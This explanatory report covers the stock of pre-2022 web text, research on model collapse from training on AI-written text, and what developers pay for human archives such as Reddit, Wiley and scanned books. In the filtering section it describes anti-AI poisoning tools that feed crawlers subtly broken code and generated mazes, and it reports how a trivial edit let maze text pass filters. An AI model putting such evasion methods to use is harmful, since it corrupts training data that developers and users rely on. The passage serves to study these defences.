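Epoch's numbers also give a rough estimate of how much web text predates 2022. If the web grew by 5% a year, the middle of Epoch's range, then the 510 trillion tokens of 2024 would have been about 460 trillion at the start of 2022. A fifth of that, or 92 trillion tokens, would be good enough for training. That is almost three times DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, without repeating any text.

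Less favourable assumptions still do not produce a shortage. The second row of the table uses the low end of Epoch's ranges for the size of the web and the usable share, and assumes 10% annual growth. The third row counts only text that Common Crawl has saved, which Epoch put at 130 trillion tokens in 2024, and assumes that half of it dates from before 2022.

| Assumption | Raw pre-2022 text (tokens) | Usable share | Usable text (tokens) | Passes needed for 33 trillion |
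|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 460 trillion | 20% | 92 trillion | 0.4 |
| Low end of Epoch's ranges | 107 trillion | 10% | 11 trillion | 3.1 |
| Common Crawl only, half of it pre-2022 | 65 trillion | 20% | 13 trillion | 2.5 |

Developers commonly make one to four passes over their data, so even the worst of these cases is within normal practice. A developer who used only pre-2022 web text could therefore still fill a training run of DeepSeek's size, although it would lack the newer material, code and scientific papers used in real runs.

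The third row is probably the most realistic, because old text is only usable if somebody kept a copy. Published estimates of the share of web links that stop working each year range from 2% to 16%. At those rates, between 10% and 58% of the pages online at the start of 2022 would be gone by the end of 2026, and site owners have edited many of the others.

The surplus is also very uneven across languages. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If the same share holds for tokens, the central estimate leaves about 1.2 trillion usable tokens of Chinese web text from before 2022. A model trained only on that text would need 27 passes over it to reach 33 trillion tokens. Developers mix languages, but the Chinese government considers the gap serious enough to have a plan for national AI datasets that runs to 2028.

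### Getting more from the same text

Forecasts depend heavily on how far repetition can stretch a dataset. In the standard study, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) gave models less text and looked for ways to make up the loss. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the study found that repeating the remaining text or adding computer code could compensate for a cut of up to 75%. In other words, four passes over a quarter of the text did about as well as one pass over all of it. The study also suggests that repetition can make a dataset worth at most three to 15 times its size. Epoch chose five because reaching the top of that range would take wastefully many passes.

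After many passes, the model starts to overfit, memorising particular passages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Researchers have since found ways to delay this. One is weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes it less likely to store one-off details. Developers have used weight decay for years, but Kim and colleagues (2026) found that it needs to be much stronger when training on repeated data.

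Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using a small model with 257 million parameters and only 100 million tokens of distinct text. They measured its loss, a score for how badly it predicts unseen text. Using much stronger weight decay than usual and retuning the other settings lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then also trained the model to predict the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden at random. This took extra computing power but helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

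These are useful gains, but the largest dataset in the experiments held 400 million tokens, about 80,000 times fewer than DeepSeek used. Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of distinct text hurts large models more than small ones. At full scale, the methods may therefore work less well or matter more, and only much bigger experiments would show which.

Better filtering has already delayed the date of exhaustion more than repetition has, mainly by making ordinary web pages usable, but a gain that large is hard to repeat. Epoch's team expects only modest gains from selecting more carefully among pages that are already good enough, and cites one study in which the benefit was similar to having 20% more data. Filters now also have to keep out machine-generated pages. DeepSeek removed "batched auto-generated and templated content" from its web data, according to The Decoder.

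### Print and private text

Large reserves of human writing have never been on the public web. Printed books are the most obvious example, and some developers buy and scan them. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different books. At 100,000 tokens each, they would come to 13 trillion tokens, less than half the amount in DeepSeek's training run, and developers already have many of them. Books are attractive because they are well written and cover subjects that the web covers badly.

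Private text is a much bigger reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Adding all of it to the indexed web would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, because training datasets more than double in size every year. The team doubts that much of it will ever be available. Training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, the writing is probably worse than typical web text, and competing companies each hold part of it.

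Paying people to write more would also be impractical. The same team calculates that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts for small amounts of specialised material is more realistic. DePue estimates total spending on training data from outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and predicts that it will exceed $100 billion by 2030.

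### Reinforcement learning

Developers have also put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that needs much less human text. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the developer needs only the problem and a way to check the solution, because the model produces the working itself. This makes up for a shortage, noted in an article by Goldman Sachs, of text in which people show the steps of their reasoning.

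Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of good web text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. If that is right, Sutskever was largely right about pretraining, and people who took him to be predicting a general slowdown were wrong.

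Reinforcement learning can run short of material too. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and DePue warns that developers are "quickly running dry of hard tasks". Forethought says that skills learned this way still seem to transfer poorly from one kind of work to another, so developers may have to build separate exercises for each. But they can keep writing new exercises.

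### Why a finite stock need not stop progress

Training does not use text up, so a developer can train a better model next year on the same 33 trillion tokens it used this year. The question is how much models can improve without more text.

A widely used formula for pretraining loss gives a partial answer. It treats the loss as the sum of three terms:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. If D is fixed, a developer can shrink the second term by building a bigger model, but the third term stays the same. In a simplified calculation with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that bigger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled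 off. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of text harms bigger models more, which suggests that the true figure may be lower.

The formula also assumes that training methods stay the same, but they keep changing. Epoch's team cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, partly because newer methods learn more from each token. If that continues, a fixed stock of text becomes more useful every year. So Epoch's forecast that text would run out did not imply that AI would stop improving, and the team expected developers to find ways around the limit.

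The harder problem is knowledge that nobody has written down. DePue argues that no gain in efficiency can replace information missing from the data, such as the undocumented routines of a workplace. Forethought gives the example of newly invented techniques. Today's models have learned about the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, from the millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs people have written about it since 2017. A technique invented in 2026 has no such literature, and text from before 2022 cannot supply it.

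## Does training on AI-written text make models worse?

AI text is now on roughly a quarter of web pages, so developers who train models on web text are training them partly on the output of earlier models. This can make the new models worse. In experiments where each model learns only from the previous model's output, quality falls with each round. The damage is limited when researchers keep the original data and add AI text to it. AI text that developers generate on purpose and select carefully can speed up training. The effect of the unlabelled AI text already on the web is less certain. A comparison of models trained on 96 web snapshots found no sign of serious harm, but it stopped in 2024 and could not isolate the effect of AI text.

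### How a chain of models loses rare cases

The worry comes mainly from a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues). It describes a chain of models in which the first trains on human-made data and generates a new dataset, the second trains only on that dataset and generates another, and so on.

Three kinds of error build up when each model is trained on the previous model's output. The first is sampling error, because a finite sample leaves things out by chance. A model may also be too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Finally, the training procedure may produce a poor fit. Shumailov and colleagues treat sampling error as the main one because it would occur even with a perfect model and perfect training.

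Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain moth. A perfect model of these texts would mention the moth at the same rate. But if it generates only 500 texts, there is a 61% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a second model trained only on those 500 texts can't learn that the moth exists, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Common subjects are much less likely to disappear. Over many rounds, items keep disappearing until only one is left, and each item's chance of being the last one equals its share of the original data.

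Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early collapse". In "late collapse", the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data.

### The simplest case

The process is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, the bell curve. Each round starts with n numbers drawn from the current distribution. A new normal distribution is then fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The next round starts with n numbers drawn from the fitted distribution.

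The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so these distances come out slightly too small. On average the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round, and after t rounds:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Most runs keep less than that, because a few that keep much more pull up the average. Half of the runs end with less than about 13%.

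Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues used this corrected version. The average variance across runs then stays the same, but they proved that the variance in any single run still eventually falls towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel out, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

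Larger samples lose variance far more slowly. With a billion numbers per round instead of 100, a hundred rounds would remove only 0.00001% of the expected variance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about collections of separate items, such as words, in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. The expected number of rounds until only one distinct item remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of how varied the original data are. If that held for web text, they write, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. So if AI text harms real models, chance omissions are probably not the main reason, and systematic faults in how models learn and generate text are a more likely cause.

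### The test on a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset, in this case Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. This produced a dataset of the same size for the next round of fine-tuning.

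The researchers measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model's predictions of the next token are. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Models fine-tuned only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse than that, though still much better than with no fine-tuning. When each round included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. In one sample, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

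The team probably made matters worse by generating text with beam search. This method keeps only the most likely continuations, so even the first generated dataset must have contained little unusual wording.

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that early developers had an advantage. They warned that training new models might become increasingly difficult without web data from before the mass adoption of language models, or direct access to human writing at scale. But their test with 10% of the original articles suggests that a modest reserve of human text prevents most of the damage, at least over a few rounds of training.

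### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each new dataset replaces the last, since new pages on the web are added to the old ones. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared replacing the old data with adding to it.

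The models got steadily worse at predicting unseen stories when each round's generated stories replaced the previous dataset, but they stayed as good or improved slightly when the researchers added the generated stories to all the earlier data. The larger volume of data does not explain this, because models trained on purely generated datasets that grew just as fast still got worse, though more slowly.

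For linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the team could calculate the difference exactly. Let C be the test error of the first model, which learns only from real data. After k rounds:

replacing: error = C × k

accumulating: error = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which never exceeds C × π²/6, or about 1.64 × C

Each round introduces new random error. If new data replace the old, all of that error carries over to the next model. If data accumulate, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the training set when it is added, and because the formula measures squared error, the batch adds only 1/i² as much error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times C with replacement and 1.63 times C with accumulation, even though real data make up only a hundredth of the accumulated total.

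*Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports the same contrast in three other settings, including fine-tuning language models and repeatedly fitting normal distributions.

Although the error stays limited, the 99 generated batches bring no benefit in this calculation. A hundred batches of real data would have cut the error to roughly a hundredth of C. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation can produce a worse model than real data alone. In a test with photographs of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

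The language experiment also provides little evidence about human writing specifically, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its original dataset, TinyStories. Retaining that dataset kept the models stable.

### Can a small share do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion by asking a different question. Building on their earlier paper *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they looked at how much a model gains from more data. In the simplest version of their linear regression:

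test error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here n is the total number of examples, d the number of parameters, σ² the amount of noise, p the synthetic share of the data and c² a measure of how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. If the synthetic share stays fixed, only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows, so the error never falls below p² × c². The table sets σ² and c² to 1.

| Synthetic share | Error that more data can't remove | Examples per parameter at which the two terms are equal |
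|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 16 |

Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a share of AI-written text that can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their result with a figure of 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, because any fixed share leaves some permanent error. But at 1% the error is so small that a developer would notice it only with a vast amount of data per parameter. A share of 25% is more worrying if the formula carries over to language models, because the error would start to matter at amounts of data that developers already use.

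The team's test on language models gives partial support. They trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of two sets of children's stories. One set stood in for real data, though an AI model had again written it, and a GPT-2 model generated the other. Even moderate shares of the GPT-2 stories slowed the improvement from adding data. The researchers expected the improvement to eventually stop, but their runs did not go that far.

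A developer could give synthetic data less weight in training, but would first have to identify which data are synthetic. In this model, the best weight for synthetic data approaches zero as real data become plentiful.

Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data broadly, as any data that differ systematically from the data used to test the model. By that definition, human text from 2019 is "synthetic" for a model that must handle the language and events of 2026. Relying on that text also leaves an error that more of it can't remove.

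### Eight meanings of collapse

These results look contradictory mainly because people use the word "collapse" for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define it as a rise in average error, whether any rise at all, a disastrous one or one without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose nearly all its variety, lose or blur whole categories, lose rare cases or contain things with no basis in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

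Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that error does not grow without limit if data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that adding data does not help if a fixed share is synthetic. Both findings can be true of the same model. Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

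The definition can also change within a paper. In the normal-distribution proof by Shumailov and colleagues, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts at random, not because rare cases disappear. They also note that in an early version of the OPT-125m test, perplexity rose, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

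Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that AI text on the web won't make future models useless, but that models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer is not neutral, having helped lead the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. The forecast is still right about a gap in the evidence, because most of these experiments report averages, and a model can keep a good average score while getting worse at minority dialects or obscure subjects.

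### When people keep writing

Many of the experiments add no new human data after the first round, although people continue to write new text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes a test in which each round added a fixed mixture of real and generated images, without labels. The models ended up better than the first one as long as some of the new images were real, but never improved on it when all of them were generated.

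The same test shows how much it could help to label generated images. The dataset grew from 5,000 real images to a total of 45,000 images. The researchers scored the models by how far their output differed from real images, so lower is better. The last model scored 9.7 when all the added images were real, and three to four points worse when a quarter of them were generated. Labels would have made it possible to remove the generated images and train on the remaining 35,000 real ones, which were enough for a score of 10.3. A model trained on only 15,000 real images scored 13.8, so adding 10,000 unlabelled generated images to the 35,000 real ones did nearly as much damage as removing 20,000 of the real ones.

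The models that generated these images were fairly weak, and a current chatbot probably imitates human prose much better than they imitated photographs. Even so, the test supports the idea that old text is valuable mainly because its origin is known.

AI-written text on the web also comes from many different models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) found in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that a model can learn things from another model's output that were missing from its own training data. The drawback is that the models become more alike.

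### Do newer web snapshots train worse models?

The most direct test on real web data comes from *FineWeb*, which describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, built a 15-trillion-token training corpus from Common Crawl. Hugging Face's researchers noticed that some Common Crawl snapshots produced better models than others, so they trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 snapshots, using 27 billion tokens of filtered text per model, and compared their scores on standard tests.

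Scores varied a lot between snapshots, but the last few snapshots did well. The team checked the most common web addresses and test leakage for an explanation but found nothing conclusive.

They also wondered whether text from ChatGPT had helped. As a rough measure, they counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The count was steady until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The newest snapshots therefore contained more AI text, yet models trained on them still performed well. The researchers concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

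This evidence has three limitations. First, the newest snapshots dated from early 2024, before most of the growth in AI text that Visokay and colleagues measured. Second, Hugging Face trained each model on 27 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what leading developers use, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) acknowledges that most of the project's experiments were small. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula predicts that synthetic data matter most when a developer has so much data that other errors are already small. Third, snapshots differ in much more than their AI text, since the crawler visits different sites and the sites change.

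A cleaner experiment would train three models from a single recent snapshot. The first would train on all of it, the second on all but the pages that a detector flags as AI-written, and the third on all but an equal number of similar pages that the detector did not flag. To follow the effect over time, researchers could start from *TiC-LM* (2025), which divides English Common Crawl text into 114 monthly sets from May 2013 to July 2024, each processed without using data from later months. They would have to add newer snapshots to cover the growth in AI text after July 2024.

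Recent text also has advantages that may outweigh the harm from AI text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models trained on text from a recent period with models trained on text from all previous years. The recent text often led to better predictions of the following year's web pages and medical papers, but made no difference for papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post research. Part of the advantage on web pages may come from AI text itself. If the following year's pages contain more AI text, a model trained on more of it will predict them better without necessarily being more useful.

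### Synthetic data that developers choose

A developer who makes synthetic data decides what to generate, which sources to generate it from, and what to discard, whereas nobody chose the AI text on the web for training.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this at Meta by training more than 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens each. They had a language model rewrite web pages, either as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters from keywords. They trained models on ordinary web text, on synthetic text and on mixtures of the two.

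With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten pages on their own were no faster than web text. Textbook chapters did clearly worse than web text, both on their own and as two-thirds of a mixture. A mixture with one-third textbook chapters beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens. For rewritten text, the best share settled at around 30%.

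The researchers tested the models mostly on The Pile, a collection of English text published in 2020, so the rewritten pages helped models predict writing from before ChatGPT. Some of the gain probably came from cleaning up the text, because the web text used for comparison was unfiltered. The study also covers only one round of training on synthetic text, so it doesn't show what would happen if the resulting models rewrote the web to train later models. High shares of synthetic text also worked less well for larger models.

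Rewriting existing pages works better than generating text from scratch because the facts and the range of subjects still come from the original pages. The model wrote the textbook chapters from only a few keywords and had to supply everything else itself.

Checking answers also brings in outside information. If a model solves 30 of 100 mathematics problems and a program discards the 70 wrong answers, the remaining examples are more accurate than the model that wrote them. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) summarises research in which such checks, or selection by people, kept repeated training from going wrong. Selection also pulls the model towards whatever the checker prefers, so correct answers may still lack variety.

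In distillation, developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. For example, models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write simple but coherent English from TinyStories, a dataset of stories written by larger models. Distillation can improve a model a great deal because the training text comes from a more capable one. In the collapse experiments, by contrast, researchers trained each model on the output of one that was no better.

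These methods weaken the case for old text as a raw material, but they don't remove the need for human writing. The best mixtures Kang and colleagues found were about two-thirds ordinary web text and one-third rewritten web pages.

### What filters catch and what they miss

Developers always clean and filter web text before training on it. Their software extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules about features such as punctuation and repetition, and removes near-duplicates. Some developers add a classifier that scores quality. For one version of its corpus, Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 3 to rate pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to remove 92% of the text. Models trained on the remaining text did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This procedure doesn't check for AI-written text, and a fluent chatbot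 explanation may well score higher than a person's forum post.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied tools that opponents of AI use to sabotage training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers text and computer code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a widely used set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of that output passed filtering, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the figure to 91.9%.

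Very little of this material has reached training data so far. Zhang and colleagues found 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. But the filters check a text's form rather than its accuracy, so a filter that passes deliberate errors will also pass the accidental ones in AI-written articles.

A developer can also use an AI detector. The detector in the earlier example, which catches 90% of AI text, cut the share of pages with AI text from about 27% to 3.7%. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the harm depends on the square of that share, so filtering would reduce it about 55-fold while also removing 2% of the human pages. The real benefit would be smaller if the missed pages were worse than the rest or if the detector was out of date, but an imperfect filter can still provide most of it. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that research on collapse offers no procedure for deciding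 whether an unlabelled corpus is safe to use, so developers have to find out by training on it.

### How much old text would be enough?

Researchers broadly agree that developers should keep some human text in every round of training. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves, for a simplified training process, that models stay stable once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggests capping the synthetic share at 60% to 90% for creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These rules of thumb imply that at least 10% to 90% of the data should be human, depending on the use.

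Existing copies of pre-2022 text could meet even demanding targets. By a cautious estimate, Common Crawl's old snapshots contain 13 trillion usable tokens. They could supply two-thirds of a training run as large as DeepSeek's in fewer than two passes, or a 10% reserve without repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues considered whether someone should set human text aside for the future and concluded that the leading developers already have that text. Vu and colleagues found that early versions of several model families reused older datasets, although companies have published few details since 2023.

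None of the experiments shows that the human text has to be old. But old text is currently the easiest to identify as human, so it is a sensible reserve and a useful standard for checking whether a new model has lost rare words or subjects.

Developers have far less pre-2022 text in most other languages than in English. The free detector Open Pangram also misses more AI-written text outside English, so newer pages are harder to filter.

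## What do AI developers pay for human-written archives?

No deal with published terms shows AI developers paying extra for text because it dates from before 2022, even though such a date is good evidence that a person wrote it. Developers pay tens of millions of dollars a year for access to Reddit, and about $10 each for secondhand books that they cut up and scan. In return they mostly get new material, well-edited writing, permission to show text to users, or a safer legal position. The best hint that some buyers care about the date is a list of 3,001 books, mostly from 2020 and 2021, that a company sent to Dutch booksellers in 2026, though no sale from that list has come to light.

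### Reddit

Reddit has the best-documented licences. According to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), it announced a deal with Google for $60 million a year in February 2024, on the day it filed to go public. A deal with OpenAI followed in May. Neither deal's price is official. mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, which summarises the company's filings, traces the Google figure to a Reuters report with unnamed sources. The usual figure for OpenAI, $70 million a year, is an estimate. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal* assumed that licensing made up 10% of Reddit's revenue, or about $130 million, and subtracted Google's $60 million.

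The $70 million obtained by subtraction doesn't fit Reddit's 2024 results. Reddit reports licensing as part of "other revenue", together with products it sells directly to users, and that category totaled $114.7 million in 2024. It reached $140 million in 2025, so $70 million may be about right for a full year. Sherwood News puts Reddit's 2024 licensing income at more than $200 million, but that is probably the total value of the contracts Reddit signed in January 2024, $203 million over two to three years.

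The buyers get new Reddit posts as people write them, through a direct data connection, and a further transfer of data every quarter. Google said the connection helps it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content. The licence therefore covers both training and display, and no published term prices old posts separately. The licence also spares the buyer a lawsuit like the ones Reddit filed against Anthropic in June 2025 and the AI search company Perplexity that October, which accused both of taking its content without a licence.

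Both deals came up for renewal in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, but Reddit had not announced a renewal when it reported its third-quarter results in late October. At the end of September, Reddit had yet to earn $62.4 million from its existing contracts, which were mostly for licensing. It expected to earn $30.5 million of that in 2027, about a fifth of its "other revenue" for 2025, so most of its 2027 licensing income depends on contracts it has yet to sign.

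Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July after it announced no new AI deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Chief executive Steve Huffman told investors that licensing was "an expanding marketplace" but would not discuss particular agreements. Asianet Newsable reports a Wells Fargo forecast of $550 million from AI deals. The business is small for now, with other revenue making up $48 million of Reddit's $895 million in the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026).

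In the next round of deals, Reddit wants chatbots to name it as their source and send users to the site. It has also looked into "dynamic pricing", under which the fee would rise as Reddit content became more important to AI answers. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* also describes this plan. Such a fee would reward content that helps answer current questions, so a 2026 post about a new phone could earn more than a 2015 post about an old one.

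Reddit also planned to test a login-only version of its site, starting in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from copying its content. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) gives user engagement and advertising as the other reasons. Requiring a login would protect new posts much better than old ones, because it wouldn't affect copies that people have already made.

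### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and newspapers

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, comes closer to selling an old archive. New questions fell from about 200,000 a month in 2014 to 50,000 a month in late 2025, so most of what it can license is several years old. The company sells AI developers access through a product called Stack Data Licensing, which Stack Overflow (2025) promotes without giving a price. A public price for this licence might have been the best evidence of what older text is worth. The company's annual revenue is about $115 million, but most of that comes from software for companies' internal use.

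Anyone may copy Wikipedia for free, including its pre-2022 versions. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have still signed deals with the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, to get current articles faster and more conveniently than they could by crawling the site.

News groups usually sell several things in one deal. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. The deal covers current and archived articles and allows OpenAI to display them in answers. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to license articles from The New York Times, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. Under that deal, Amazon can train its models on the articles and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. Neither deal has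 a public breakdown showing how much of the price is for the archive.

Publishers have a pressing reason to care how AI products display their work. USA Today's traffic from Google searches fell by almost half in the year to June 2026, and Business Insider's by more than 85%, according to Quartz (2026). Reuters was among the companies reconsidering whether to keep working with Google. A publisher losing readers to AI answers will want links and credit as well as a fee, and links and credit have little to do with the age of the text.

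### Academic publishers

Wiley, an American publisher of academic books and journals, is unusual in reporting its AI sales. They rose from $23 million in the 2024 fiscal year to about $40 million in 2025 and $49 million in 2026, according to *Wiley Expects AI Sales to Multiply* (Hershberger, 2026). Only $8 million of the 2026 total was recurring income. The sales are also irregular, with $29 million coming in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Publishers Weekly, 2025).

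In June 2026, Wiley's chief executive, Matthew Kissner, said that four developers of language models license the company's content for training and that most of them have bought more than once (*Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call*). He said another 19 companies, including seven of the ten largest drug makers, subscribe to "knowledge feeds" for their own AI tools. A subscription typically costs six figures a year for one collection in one department.

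Kissner was pitching his company to investors, and some of his language was pure promotion ("Wiley is that gold"). The repeat purchases are better evidence, because a developer that has already tried the material has some idea of its worth. He based his case for Wiley's content on peer review, trust and depth in fields such as medicine and chemistry, qualities that a chemistry journal from 2025 has as much as one from 2015.

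Wiley has also bought an archive outright. In 2026 it paid about $450 million for Emerald Publishing, which has nearly 500 journals and half a million older items. Kissner said the purchase would strengthen Wiley's position in AI, but he justified the price as seven times annual earnings after planned savings. Over 90% of Emerald's revenue recurs each year, mostly from institutions that want its journals, so the price is weak evidence of what AI developers would pay for the back issues.

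The known terms of these deals are as follows.

| Licence | Price | Old text | New text | Display to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit to Google | About $60 million a year | Not priced separately | Yes, continuously | Yes |
| Stack Overflow to AI developers | Not public | Most of the archive is old | Yes | Not public |
| Wikimedia to five AI companies | Not public | Free to everyone | Yes, faster than by crawling | Free to everyone |
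| News Corp to OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The New York Times to Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Not priced separately | Yes | Summaries and excerpts |
| Wiley to model developers | Part of $49 million in fiscal 2026 | Yes | Not public | Not public |
| Wiley to other companies | Six figures a year per collection | Yes | Yes | In the customer's own tools |

A licence also protects the buyer against copyright claims by the seller over the uses it covers. It gives no protection against anyone else.

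### How Anthropic bought and scanned books

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought printed books instead. In January 2023 one of its co-founders suggested that a model could learn "how to write well" from books instead of copying "low quality internet speak". A year later the company began Project Panama, which a planning document quoted by Price (2026) in the *Washington Post* described as an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world". To run it, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had helped create Google's book-scanning project two decades earlier.

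Anthropic bought books in batches of tens of thousands from secondhand dealers, including Better World Books and World of Books. A contractor sliced off the spines with a hydraulic cutter, fed the loose pages through fast scanners and sent the paper for recycling. The contractor's proposal covered 500,000 to two million books over six months. Within about a year Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, though the exact figures are blacked out in the public filings. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know* lists the Strand, a New York bookshop, among the sellers, but the shop says it sold Anthropic nothing.

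The passages that reporters have quoted from the documents are about good writing. Saueurs (2026), in *Project Panama*, adds that Anthropic's executives hoped to avoid model collapse, which would be a reason to prefer books that predate AI-generated text. Saueurs quotes nothing from the documents to support this, and other reporters would probably have quoted such a useful line if it existed.

### The ruling and the settlement

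Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of printed books, because the company had paid for each copy and destroyed it, and nobody had shown that the digital copies ever left the company. "One replaced the other," he wrote, according to TechSpot. Destroying the books upset many readers but helped Anthropic in court.

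The ruling did not cover the millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. In August 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the downloads, without admitting wrongdoing. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports.

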